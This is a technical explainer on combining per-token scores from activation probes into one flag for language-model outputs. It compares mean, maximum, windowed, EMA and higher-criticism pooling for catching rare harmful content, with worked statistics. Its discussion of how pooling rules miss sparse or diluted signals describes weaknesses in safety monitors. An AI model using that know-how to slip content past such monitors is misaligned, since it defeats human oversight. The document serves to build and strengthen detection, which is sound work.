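# Combining per-token internal signals to detect rare features in language model outputs

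## How token scores become one decision

Large language models compute intermediate values as they process text, and these values carry information about what the text contains. Researchers train small classifiers on them to detect harmful instructions, invented facts or deception. Such a classifier scores each token, which is a word or fragment of a word, but a chatbot operator needs to decide whether to flag the whole answer. A pooling rule is a function that combines the token scores into one, and a badly chosen rule can lose evidence that is plain in the individual scores.

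### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation holds 8,192 numbers. The layers mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the word "heat" has a different activation in a recipe than in a chemistry lesson.

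A probe is a small classifier whose input is an activation. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they attached a linear classifier to every layer of a network to measure how well a flat boundary could separate the classes there. The probe leaves the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe consists of a vector of weights $w$, one for each number in the activation, and a constant $b$. Its score at token $t$, with activation $x_t$, is

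$$z_t = w^\top x_t + b.$$

A high $z_t$ is evidence for the feature. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps this raw score, called the logit, to a number between 0 and 1 that one can treat as a probability.

Probes are attractive because they need little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking requests for weapons information, estimates that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the classifier takes about 8 billion.

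Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an essay on the history of pesticides. The answer is 1,000 tokens long and harmless except for two sentences, totaling 40 tokens, that explain how to poison someone with a gardening product. A good probe gives high scores to many of those 40 tokens and low scores to almost all the others. The operator pools the 1,000 scores into one number and flags the answer if it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

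To train the probe, developers need labeled examples. Labeling each of 1,000 tokens by hand is slow, so they usually give the whole text one label. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give one label to each exchange (a prompt and its response), although their system must score every token so that it can stop a response midway. The crudest way to get a label for each token is to copy the text's label onto all of them, which in the pesticide essay would mark 960 harmless tokens as harmful.

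This problem is older than language models. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) addresses it for audio, where an annotator notes that a ten-second clip contains a certain sound but not when it occurs. Learning from labels on groups of items, or bags, is called multiple instance learning (MIL). By convention, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. This suits the poisoned essay, since two sentences are enough to make it harmful, but it suits a hostile tone less well because the evidence may be spread thinly across every sentence.

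### Two kinds of rarity

The feature is rare within the essay because only 40 of its 1,000 tokens are signal tokens, meaning tokens whose activations carry evidence of the feature. If each signal token scores 6 and every other token scores 0, the average is 0.24. This weakening of the signal is called dilution, and its severity depends on the pooling rule.

Harmful answers are also rare among all the answers a chatbot produces. Pooling does not change that, so the detector must make very few errors on ordinary text. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts with the feature that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without the feature that it flags. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so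 only 0.9% of its flags are correct. With the same TPR, cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises the correct share to about 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises the share to 47%.

A balanced test set hides all of this. If half the texts were harmful, 99% of the flags from the detector with the 1% FPR would be correct. Balanced sets are common. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), for example, balanced every test set in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, their paper on detecting user prompts and conversations in which much is at stake.

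Developers of deployed systems choose thresholds to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Even at that rate, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be right. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) choose thresholds for a detector of cyberattack prompts by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which the false alarm rate on unrelated traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. They chose this weighting because real attacks are rare.

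The acceptable FPR depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag blocks the user's answer, 1% is far too high. If it only sends the text to a slower and more accurate classifier, a higher rate mainly adds computing time, which is why McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes as a first filter.

### Measuring a detector across thresholds

Each threshold gives a TPR and an FPR, and researchers often plot these pairs as a curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The area under this receiver operating characteristic curve is the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

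AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the FPR axis, so the range below 1%, where a deployed detector has to work, can change the area by at most 0.01. A detector that catches nothing until its FPR reaches 1% and everything from there on has an AUROC of 0.99, but it is useless to an operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.5%.

Real detectors show a milder version of this. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, yet the best of them catches only 43% of high-stakes texts at an FPR of 1%. (The best language model that they used as a classifier catches 55%.)

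Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study on prompts alone, therefore use log-space AUROC, which measures the area with the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale, between 0.001 and 0.1. Scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \mathrm{TPR}(\mathrm{FPR}=10^{u})\,du.$$

In log space, false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%, and the imaginary detector's score drops from 0.99 to 0.5. A random guesser scores about 0.02 on this scale, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary one, so a log-space AUROC of 0.3 is poor but well above chance. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for its best probe on exchanges about biological weapons, with the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.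 Averaged over two test sets, the ordinary AUROC is 98.21% and the log-space AUROC is 82.15%. On the harder set, the log-space AUROC is 68.29%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues find the TPR at a single low FPR too noisy, because the threshold for a low FPR can depend on very few texts. In the chemistry tests by He and colleagues, which use 3,127 harmless texts, an FPR of 0.1% means about three false alarms. The logarithmic measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One of the harmless sets has only 50 texts, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2%, and most of the logarithmic range depends on the one or two highest-scoring texts.

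### The fixed pooling rules

A fixed rule uses the same formula for every text and has no trained parameters. The alternative is a rule that learns from data which tokens to weight. The table applies common fixed rules to two runs of ten token scores. In the first run, one token scores 6, its two neighbours score 2 each, and the rest score 0. In the second, all ten tokens score 1.

| Rule | Formula | Scores (0,0,0,6,0,0,2,2,0,0) | Ten scores of 1 |
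|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 6 | 1 |
| Last token | $z_n$ | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the top $k$, with $k=2$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T_k} z_t$, where $T_k$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring tokens | 4 | 1 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window $m=2$ | $\max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} z_{i+j}$ | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA), $\alpha=0.5$ | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ and $E_0=0$ | 3 | 0.999 |
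| Softmax-weighted mean, temperature $\phi=1$ | $\sum_t \omega_t z_t$, where $\omega_t = e^{z_t/\phi}/\sum_s e^{z_s/\phi}$ | 5.76 | 1 |

The two runs have the same mean, so no threshold on the mean can separate them. A threshold of 2 on the maximum, the top-2 mean, the best window, the EMA or the softmax flags the first run but not the second. The last-token rule scores the second run higher than the first.

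Whether the first run should score higher depends on whether the 6 marks a real instruction for poisoning someone or a false spike on an alarming word. McKenzie and colleagues give an example of a false spike, though their probe used learned weights. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency". Under the maximum, one such token is enough to flag an entire text, and longer texts have more chances to contain one.

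In *What are Models Thinking about?*, a paper on hallucinations in model outputs, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a rule that classifies each token separately and flags the response if any token is positive. If all tokens share one threshold, this is the same as applying that threshold to the highest token score.

The reason to score only the last token is that its activation can hold a summary of everything before it. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that the model compresses and filters earlier information, so pooling over the sequence can recover signal that no single position keeps. To make a good summary more likely, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then score the question's last token.

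Rules that require more than one high token fall between the mean and the maximum. The mean of the top $k$ equals the maximum when $k=1$ and the plain mean when $k=n$. It ignores position, so the 6 and one of the 2s count together even though two tokens separate them. He and colleagues use a variant that averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the 8 highest-scoring windows. They want several windows to support a flag because harmless expert discussion of biology or chemistry shares its vocabulary with dangerous requests.

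A windowed score, by contrast, depends on where the harmful tokens are. McKenzie and colleagues use the maximum of rolling means over windows of 40 tokens. If the two harmful sentences in the pesticide essay are adjacent, one window covers them exactly, and the other 960 tokens don't affect its average. If they are far apart, the best window holds one harmful sentence of perhaps 20 tokens and 20 tokens of filler, so the filler dilutes the average, though less than it would across the whole essay. A narrower window avoids this dilution but smooths less.

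The EMA does a similar job with less memory. Each new score enters with weight $\alpha$, and the influence of older scores shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ at every step. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a rolling mean needs all the recent scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the EMA for deployment for that reason. In the first run of the table, $E_t$ rises to 3 at the fourth token, falls to 0.75 by the sixth and climbs to about 1.69 on the two 2s. A smaller weight makes the average respond more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value He and colleagues use, the lone 6 lifts the average only to 0.6, and it peaks at 0.77 on the second 2. The ten scores of 1 bring it to 0.65, so the two runs end up much closer together.

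The last row of the table weights each token in proportion to $e^{z_t/\phi}$, where $z_t$ is the token's score and the temperature $\phi$ controls how steeply the weight rises with the score. As $\phi$ grows, every $z_t/\phi$ approaches 0, so every exponential approaches 1 and each weight approaches $1/n$, which gives the mean. As $\phi$ shrinks towards 0, the ratio of any lower-scoring token's weight to the top token's weight, $e^{-(z_{\max}-z_t)/\phi}$, approaches 0, which gives the maximum. The first run of scores gives 1.03 at a temperature of 100, 1.95 at 5 (the setting used by McKenzie and colleagues), 5.76 at 1 and 5.997 at 0.5.

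The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling all scores sharpens the weights exactly as much as halving the temperature does. McFee and colleagues pool probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and point out that a rule that looks close to the maximum can then behave almost like an average. At temperature 1, the largest possible weight among $n$ items is $e/(e+n-1)$, which for 1,000 items is 0.0027, compared with 0.001 under the plain mean. They therefore learn the sharpness, the inverse of the temperature, together with the rest of the model.

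An operator may want to stop an answer before the model finishes it, so it matters how the pooled score changes as tokens arrive. With the maximum, the rolling means and the EMA peak, the score can only rise or stay level, so a flag stays raised. The mean can fall, as it does in the first run, from 1.5 after four tokens to 1 after ten. With a threshold of 1.2, the detector would stop that answer if it checked after four tokens but pass it if it waited for the end.

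### Scoring first or pooling first

All these formulas score each token and then pool the scores. One can also pool the activations into a single vector and score that vector once. For a linear probe and the mean, the result is the same either way:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big(w^\top x_t + b\big).$$

Published descriptions therefore differ more than the methods do. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* defines mean pooling as an average of activations, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and averages the scores. The second procedure has the practical advantage of keeping the token scores, which one can use to colour the text and find the sentence responsible.

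When the maximum is used, scoring tokens before pooling can give a different result from pooling their activations first. Pooling activations by maximum takes the largest value in each dimension, possibly from different tokens. For example, two tokens might have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). Under the weights (1, 1), both tokens score 3, so the maximum score is 3. The pooled vector is (3, 3), which matches neither token, and it scores 6. Under the weights (1, −1), the tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is still 3, but the pooled vector scores 0. The first token's strong signal is lost because the second token is high in a dimension that counts against the feature.

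Pooling by dimension can still work. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested it on texts given to a model as input, using classifiers for environmental, social and governance topics. Taking the maximum of each dimension across tokens worked best on the social and governance tasks, while using only the last token worked best on the environmental task. According to the paper, the maximum may help with the harder tasks because it preserves a few strong signals, which also makes it sensitive to outliers.

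Any curved function between scoring and pooling breaks the equality for the mean too. If the operator passes each token score through the sigmoid before averaging, the first run from the table gives a mean of 0.63 and the ten scores of 1 give 0.73. The two runs tied on raw scores, but now the run with the strong spike comes out lower, because the sigmoid gives a 6 only a slightly higher value than a 2. The maximum doesn't have this problem, since the sigmoid never changes which score is largest.

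### One rule for training, another for use

Developers often train a probe under one pooling rule and deploy it under another, partly because taking the maximum can cause problems during training. Training adjusts the probe by tracing each error back to the token scores that produced it, and under the maximum only the top-scoring token receives any correction. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) notes that a sound-event detector trained this way may miss further occurrences of an event in the same clip. McFee and colleagues add that early in training, when scores are close to random, the corrections depend on arbitrarily chosen items, which makes training unstable. A smoother rule spreads the corrections across more tokens.

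Some probes combine tokens differently in training than in later use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on the mean of each prompt's activations but used the peak of an exponential moving average (EMA) at evaluation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained with averages over 16 tokens, deployed an EMA for convenience, and report that they did not try the EMA in training. Some of Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes, which work on prompts, switch to a hard maximum only after training.

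Training a probe on averages and then scoring single tokens is risky, because single activations vary much more than an average over hundreds of tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues needed a stronger penalty on large weights for this reason. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a related mismatch by fitting a direction to the activation at the last token of each text and then scoring new texts by the last token, the maximum over all tokens, or the mean. The maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. For sentiment, the mean did better by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. The results show that a direction suited to the last token can give misleading scores at other tokens, and that the maximum then selects the most misleading score. They do not show that the maximum is worse in general,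 because the study did not test it with a direction fitted to all token positions.

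## A calculation: a few signal tokens among many ordinary ones

A simple statistical model allows a quantitative comparison of the mean and the maximum. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, and each ordinary token's score is drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A text with the feature also contains $s$ signal tokens, whose scores come from the same distribution shifted up by $m$ standard deviations. All scores are independent. With $m=4$, a typical signal token outscores all but about 3 in 100,000 ordinary ones.

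### The mean and the maximum at the same false-positive rate

The average of $n$ independent draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the signal tokens lift that average by $sm/n$. The lift, in units of the average's own noise, is

$$d = \frac{sm/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{sm}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so the TPR is $\Phi(d-2.33)$. With five signal tokens raised by 4, a text of 100 tokens gives $d=2$, and the mean detects 37% of such texts. At 10,000 tokens, $d$ is only 0.2 and the TPR is 2%, barely better than the 1% from random flagging. A text of that length would need 50 signal tokens to reach $d=2$.

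The maximum of a harmless text stays below a threshold $t$ only if all $n$ scores do, which has probability $\Phi(t)^n$. Setting this to $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the FPR that the operator accepts, gives

$$t_n = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\alpha)^{1/n}\big).$$

At an FPR of 1%, $t_n$ is 3.72 for 100 tokens and 4.75 for 10,000. The maximum misses a text with the feature only if every signal token and every ordinary token stays below the threshold, so

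$$\mathrm{TPR} = 1-\Phi(t_n)^{\,n-s}\,\Phi(t_n-m)^{\,s}.$$

In the short text, each signal token has a 61% chance of passing 3.72, and the chance that all five fall short is less than 1%. In the long text, each has only a 23% chance of passing 4.75, but only one of the five needs to pass.

If the signal is weak and present at every token, the ranking reverses, and the mean works better than the maximum. Raising all 100 token scores by 0.3 gives $d=3$ for the mean but raises the highest score by only 0.3.

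| Text with the feature | Mean catches | Maximum catches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 tokens raised by 4 | 37% | 99% |
| 5 of 10,000 tokens raised by 4 | 2% | 72% |
| All 100 tokens raised by 0.3 | 75% | 3% |
| All 10,000 tokens raised by 0.3 | over 99.9% | 4% |

When every token contributes, $s=n$ and $d=m\sqrt{n}$, so the mean works better on longer text. Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in generated text, work this way. *TANGO* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for the expected detection score of its watermark.

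For a small, fixed number of signal tokens, extra length hurts the mean much more than the maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports a similar pattern on real answers. It compares mean pooling with a method that takes the maximum of each learned feature. On the model Mistral-Nemo, the maximum method's lead grew from 8.1 AUROC points at a limit of 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024. The prompts and the balance of labels changed along with the length, so length may not explain all of the increase.

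### Longer texts need a different threshold

Suppose an operator uses texts of 100 tokens to set a threshold on the maximum token score, and one ordinary token in 10,000 exceeds it. The chance of a false alarm on a text of $n$ tokens is $1-(1-10^{-4})^n$, which is 1% at 100 tokens, 9.5% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. Kramár and colleagues saw a related problem in probes that weight tokens by a softmax, which flagged long prompts too often.

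In the model, the fix is to calculate $t_n$ for the length of each text. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold rises from 3.72 at 100 tokens to 4.26 at 1,000, 4.75 at 10,000 and 5.61 at a million. Because it rises so slowly, the maximum still works fairly well on long texts. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the approximation $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for large $n$, with the natural logarithm. This is too crude to use as a threshold, since at 10,000 tokens it gives 4.29, which would produce false alarms on 8.5% of harmless texts.

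An operator who scores an answer while the model is still writing it doesn't know the final length. One safe choice is to fix a maximum length $N$ and allow each token a false alarm probability of $\alpha/N$. The answer's total false alarm probability then cannot exceed $\alpha$, even if the scores depend on one another. However, this makes the threshold higher than necessary for short answers.

The threshold for the mean needs a correction in the other direction. It should fall as the text grows, because the noise in the mean shrinks. The right threshold is $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.233 at 100 tokens and 0.0233 at 10,000. If the operator keeps 0.233 for the long texts, false alarms almost disappear, but the test also misses some texts that should be easy to detect. A text of 10,000 tokens, all raised by 0.2, has $d=20$ but goes unflagged more than 99.9% of the time.

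### What a window gains and loses

If the signal tokens are adjacent, averaging over a window can help. The average of $w$ scores has noise of $1/\sqrt{w}$, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{w}$ brings the noise back to 1. A window inside the span of signal tokens then scores $m\sqrt{w}$ on average. A window that is longer than the span and covers all $s$ signal tokens scores $sm/\sqrt{w}$ on average. The best window is therefore exactly as long as the span.

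The calculation is simplest if we cut the text into non-overlapping blocks of $w$ tokens, score each block this way and take the highest score. This score is the maximum over tokens when $w = 1$ and the mean when $w = n$. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1% for 10,000 tokens, five of them raised by 4. The five are adjacent in the middle column and, for blocks of five or more tokens, fall inside one block. They are far apart in the last column and fall into five different blocks, except in the last row.

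| Block length | Five adjacent signal tokens | Five scattered signal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 65% | 1% |
| 40 | 23% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 10,000 (the mean) | 2% | 2% |

A block of the right length makes detection almost certain, and one twice as long loses little power. A block four times the right length does worse than the plain maximum. This is because a block of length $w$, longer than the signal's length $s$, reduces the best attainable score, $m\sqrt{s}$, by a factor of $\sqrt{s/w}$. Köhne and Mies (2025), in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, prove a general version of this for tests that exclude windows below a minimum length. The power such a test loses on a shorter signal depends on the ratio of the signal's length to that minimum.

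With scattered evidence, even the five-token block does far worse than the maximum.

Rolling windows overlap, so one can match a span wherever it starts. They need a higher threshold because there are more of them. For windows of five tokens, the threshold rises from 4.42 to at most 4.75, a small increase compared with the matching window's average score of 8.94.

Long windows help detect long, faint spans. If 40 adjacent tokens in the 10,000 are each raised by 0.62, a matching 40-token block catches about half of such texts, whereas the maximum catches about 1%. The 40-token windows of McKenzie and colleagues are therefore better at catching evidence spread across a sentence or two than evidence in a single word.

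### Higher criticism and the limits of detection

Neither the mean nor the maximum works well for some scattered signals. If 50 signal tokens are scattered among 10,000 and their scores are raised by 2, the mean catches 9% of these texts and the maximum 15%. Counting fairly high scores works better, because the text has more of them than usual even though none is remarkable alone. One ordinary token in 1,000 scores above 3.09, so a harmless text has 10 such tokens on average, while a text with the feature has about 17. Flagging every text with at least 19 gives an FPR of 0.7% and catches about a third of the texts with the feature.

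The best significance level at which to count depends on how many signal tokens there are and how strong they are. The operator knows neither, so higher criticism tries many levels. John Tukey suggested the idea by comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance at a single level. In his example, 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Donoho and Jin compute the standardised surplus of significant results at each of many levels and take the largest.

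For token scores, one first converts each score $z_t$ into a p-value, the probability $1-\Phi(z_t)$ that an ordinary token would score higher. One then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$, and computes

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1\le i\le n/2}\ \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(i/n-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}.$$

A fraction $i/n$ of the text's tokens have p-values of at most $p_{(i)}$, while chance predicts a fraction $p_{(i)}$. The numerator measures the excess over chance, and the denominator measures the expected noise in that excess.

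To study the limits of detection, Donoho and Jin let the text grow while the signal tokens become rarer. Each token is a signal token with probability $n^{-\beta}$, so a text has about $n^{1-\beta}$ of them, and a larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal. They write the shift as $m=\sqrt{2r\log n}$. At $r=1$ a typical signal token would be about as high as the highest ordinary one, and they consider values of $r$ below that. For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, the detection boundary is

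$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

If $r<\rho^*(\beta)$, the FPR and FNR of any test add up to nearly 1 in long texts, which is no better than guessing. If $r>\rho^*(\beta)$, both rates can go to zero as texts get longer. The test that compares the exact probabilities of the scores with and without the feature achieves this, but it requires the values of $\beta$ and $r$. Higher criticism achieves it without them.

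The maximum succeeds only if $r>(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. This threshold matches the optimal boundary for $\beta\ge 3/4$ and lies above it for smaller $\beta$. The maximum is therefore optimal up to about $n^{1/4}$ signal tokens, but between $n^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt{n}$ it needs a larger shift than the optimal boundary requires. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these limits are 10 and 100. With 50 signal tokens, the smallest detectable shift according to the boundary formulas is 1.18 for higher criticism and 1.49 for the maximum.

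The mean fails throughout this range, because $d$ shrinks towards zero as the text grows when there are fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ signal tokens. Donoho and Jin prove the corresponding result for Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values. With more than $\sqrt{n}$ signal tokens, the mean can work even if the shift is small.

The maximum falls short because, for faint signals ($r$ below 1/4), the best cut is near $2m$. Raising the cut above $m$ discards signal tokens, but at first it discards ordinary tokens even faster. When $m$ is small, $2m$ is well below the highest ordinary scores, and the maximum doesn't use the scores in that region.

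These boundaries are useful for ranking the rules but are a poor guide to how strong a signal must be in a text of ordinary length. For five signal tokens in 10,000, the formula gives 2.5 as the smallest detectable shift, but at that shift the maximum catches only 7% of texts at an FPR of 1%. Donoho and Jin calculate a case just inside the detectable region where the expected surplus is still below the statistic's typical noise level at $n=10^{10}$. Experiments in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024), which applies higher criticism to watermark detection, also suggest that the method may approach its theoretical optimality slowly as $n$ grows.

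Another practical flaw in the formula above is that the smallest p-value in a harmless text is sometimes tiny by chance, which makes its term very large. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend leaving out p-values below $1/n$. In their simulations with 1,000 scores, this lowers the threshold for a 1% FPR from 10.08 to 3.95. With 125,000 scores, the threshold is 3.99, so this rule, unlike the maximum, needs almost no correction for length.

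*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language model text. Its token scores come from the words and a secret key rather than activations, but the pooling problem is the same. When a person edits a watermarked text, the edited tokens become noise and the remaining ones are the signal tokens. If a share $n^{-p}$ of the $n$ tokens still carries the watermark, and the model's uncertainty about each next word, which the watermark depends on, shrinks as $n^{-q}$, then detection is possible when $q+2p<1$, but any rule that sums token scores needs $q+p<1/2$. With $p=q=0.3$, detection is possible but every sum fails. The paper's test compares the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected by chance, much as higher criticism does, and can detect the watermark whenever $q+2p<1$.

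### Scanning for a span of unknown length

Higher criticism ignores the order of the tokens, so it wastes information when the signal tokens are adjacent. A scan statistic uses the order by computing the standardised score of every window of every length and taking the highest. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains how to lose little power when the right length is unknown.

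A text contains about $n/w$ separate windows of length $w$, and overlapping windows add little because they share most of their tokens. The highest window score in a harmless text is therefore close to $\sqrt{2\log(n/w)}$. For 10,000 tokens, this is 4.29 for single tokens but only 3.03 for windows of 100. If one threshold applies to all lengths, the shortest windows determine it, and it is higher than the longer windows need. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, prove that the plain scan is optimal only for the shortest signals. By their formula, the plain scan needs a signal $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) times as strong as necessary to detect a 100-token span in 10,000 tokens.

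Subtracting $\sqrt{2\log(n/w)}$ from each window score before taking the highest removes this handicap. In long texts, the scan then detects a span of $w$ tokens if each is raised by slightly more than

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(n/w)}{w}},$$

and no test can do better. For 10,000 tokens, the required shift is 4.3 for one token, 1.7 for five, 0.53 for 40 and 0.30 for 100. The same limit applies to a test that knows the length in advance.

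Walther reports that in simulations the subtraction overcorrects, favouring long windows over very short ones. The blocked scan avoids this by grouping windows whose lengths differ by at most a factor of about two and giving each group its own threshold, found by simulation. Because these thresholds don't rely on a formula derived for normal noise, a developer could set them from harmless texts. Chan and Walther also study averaging the evidence over all windows instead of taking the highest value. This is optimal for long spans, but very short ones have to be about 1.4 times as strong as the theoretical limit to be detected.

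### Where real token scores differ

The mean benefits most from the assumption that tokens are independent. In the pesticide essay, the 40 signal tokens raise the average by only 0.24. Under the model, the noise of an average over 1,000 tokens is 0.032, so $d$ is 7.6. But real texts probably differ in their general level, for instance because one is about chemistry and another about cooking. If this level varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging more tokens does not remove that variation. $d$ then drops to 1.2, and the mean catches 13% of such essays instead of practically all, while the maximum still catches practically all of them.

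Correlation between neighbouring tokens has a similar effect. If adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.9, which fades with distance (0.81 two tokens away, and so on), the mean's TPR in the 100-token example falls from 37% to 3%. The maximum's threshold still keeps false positives within the target rate, because correlated scores provide fewer independent chances for a false positive. Five adjacent signal tokens also provide fewer independent chances for a detection, so the maximum's TPR falls from 99% towards the 61% for a single signal token.

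Hall and Jin (2009), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, show that ordinary higher criticism also does poorly with correlated noise. They add that a detector given the correlations can use them to find scattered signals more easily than in independent noise. If the correlation is perfect, the noise is the same at every token, so the detector can subtract it.

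Because activations carry earlier context forward, one wrong word may also affect the scores of many later tokens, so $s$ can be much larger than the number of wrong words. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tracked a probe's score on the running mean of activations in text generated with a corrupted operand. The score crossed the threshold when the error appeared and stayed above it to the end, even though a single token's contribution to the mean shrinks with every further token. Later tokens may have carried the error as well, or the first jump may have been large enough to last. Either way, averaging worked better there than a count of wrong tokens would suggest.

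**Normal tails.** The maximum depends on the most extreme scores, so its performance drops most when extremes are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation has a tail that falls off more slowly. With this noise, the threshold of 3.72 for 100 tokens gives an FPR of 23% instead of 1%, and the threshold of 4.75 for 10,000 tokens flags nearly every harmless text. Raising the thresholds to 6.02 and 9.28 restores the 1% FPR, but the maximum's TPR for five tokens raised by 4 then falls from 99% to 14% in the short text and from 72% to 1% in the long one. The mean's TPR in the short text is still about 37%, because averaging makes its noise nearly normal, so the change in tail shape alone makes the mean the better rule there.

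Donoho and Jin prove that with Laplace or heavier tails, the maximum is not optimal at any $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, whereas higher criticism remains optimal throughout that range. But higher criticism needs p-values from the true noise distribution to achieve this. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives for noise of unknown shape. Scans can also fail when the noise is usually zero and occasionally large. Köhne and Mies prove that the scan with the subtracted correction then grows without limit even when there is no signal. They propose dividing each window's score by a term that depends on the window's length, instead of subtracting such a term.

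**Equal signal strength.** The mean depends only on the total signal, so it performs the same whether five tokens are each raised by 4, or one is raised by 8 and four by 3. The maximum does much better in the uneven case, where its TPR in 10,000 tokens rises from 72% to over 99.9%. Hall and Jin note that if signal strengths vary up to some limit, the detection boundary is the same as if every signal token were at that limit. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) cites a proof that higher criticism remains optimal when the signal tokens have a different variance from the ordinary ones.

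In watermarked text, a few tokens carry much of the evidence. Li and colleagues tested a detector that sums token scores on 400-token texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 87.8% of unedited texts. This fell to 64.7% when a random 5% of tokens were replaced with synonyms, and to 30.2% when the 5% with the strongest signal were replaced.

The model also assumes that an ordinary token's score has the same distribution at every position. If scores vary more at some positions, such as the start of a text, those positions produce most of the false maxima. A developer can standardise scores by position or exclude the noisiest positions.

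An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by scoring many harmless texts of similar length and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of their pooled scores. Correlations and heavy tails then affect the threshold in the same way they affect scores on real traffic. Estimating the tail for single tokens instead takes a great deal of data. For 10,000-token texts, using the maximum requires a threshold that only about one ordinary token in a million exceeds, and ten million harmless tokens would contain only about ten such tokens.

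## Sparse autoencoder features pooled over a response

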